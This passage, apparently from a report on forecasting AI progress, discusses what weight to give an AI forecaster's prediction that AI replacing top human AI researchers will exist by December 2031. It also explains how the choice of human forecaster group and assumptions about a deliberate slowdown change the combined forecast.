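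On whether AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will exist by December 2031, a reasonable weight for a strong AI forecaster is 25% to 50%, starting at 40%. The evidence for this range is much weaker than the evidence for the benchmark range, because no AI system has a scored record on five-year forecasts in any subject.

With no record at this horizon, the default is to give the AI's forecast its overall weight from shorter questions, which is near 50%. The long-range failures in the growth simulations are a reason for a somewhat lower weight, but not a much lower one, because those tests had no human forecasters and a yes-or-no question limits the error that runaway growth can cause. The human record is also poor. In 2022, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance to an Olympiad result that came three years later. Adding the AI's forecast helps less when it shares sources with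 the human forecasts, but that isn't in itself a reason to give it a lower weight.

The choice of human forecasters matters more than the weight given to the AI's forecast. In a hypothetical example, the AI forecasts 40%, a cautious panel forecasts 15%, and a group that expects rapid automation forecasts 80%.

| Human forecast | Combined, AI weight 25% | Combined, AI weight 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious panel, 15% | 21% | 28% |
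| Rapid-automation group, 80% | 70% | 60% |

Changing the AI's weight moves the combined forecast by 6 to 10 points, while changing the human group moves it by more than 30. The experts' better results on AI in 2022 are some reason to favor them over superforecasters. But by 2026 the superforecasters expected AGI and eight-hour tasks slightly sooner than the experts did, so the old difference may no longer apply. Short-range accuracy is also a poor basis for choosing a group, since it had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk in the 2022 tournament. No group has a five-year record, so giving experts, superforecasters and specialist modelers equal shares of the human forecast is easier to defend than picking one.

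Forecasts also have to make the same assumption about a deliberate slowdown in AI development before they can be averaged. If a group gives an 80% chance of reaching a milestone without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would cut that probability to 20%, the overall forecast is 62%. Averaging the 80% with a forecast that already allows for a slowdown would mix answers to two different questions.

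Several results could change the range before 2031. If AI systems answered the expert panel's questions on the same dates as the panel, their one- and two-year forecasts would show whether they predict AI progress that is too slow or too fast. ForecastBench's first three-year results, due in July 2027, will help less because they mostly concern other subjects. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If AI systems clearly outperform people on two-year AI questions, that would justify giving the AI forecast a weight above 50%. If the AI's forecast changes a lot when the question is reworded, or its advantage mostly disappears when it can't read other people's predictions, the weight should be below 25%.
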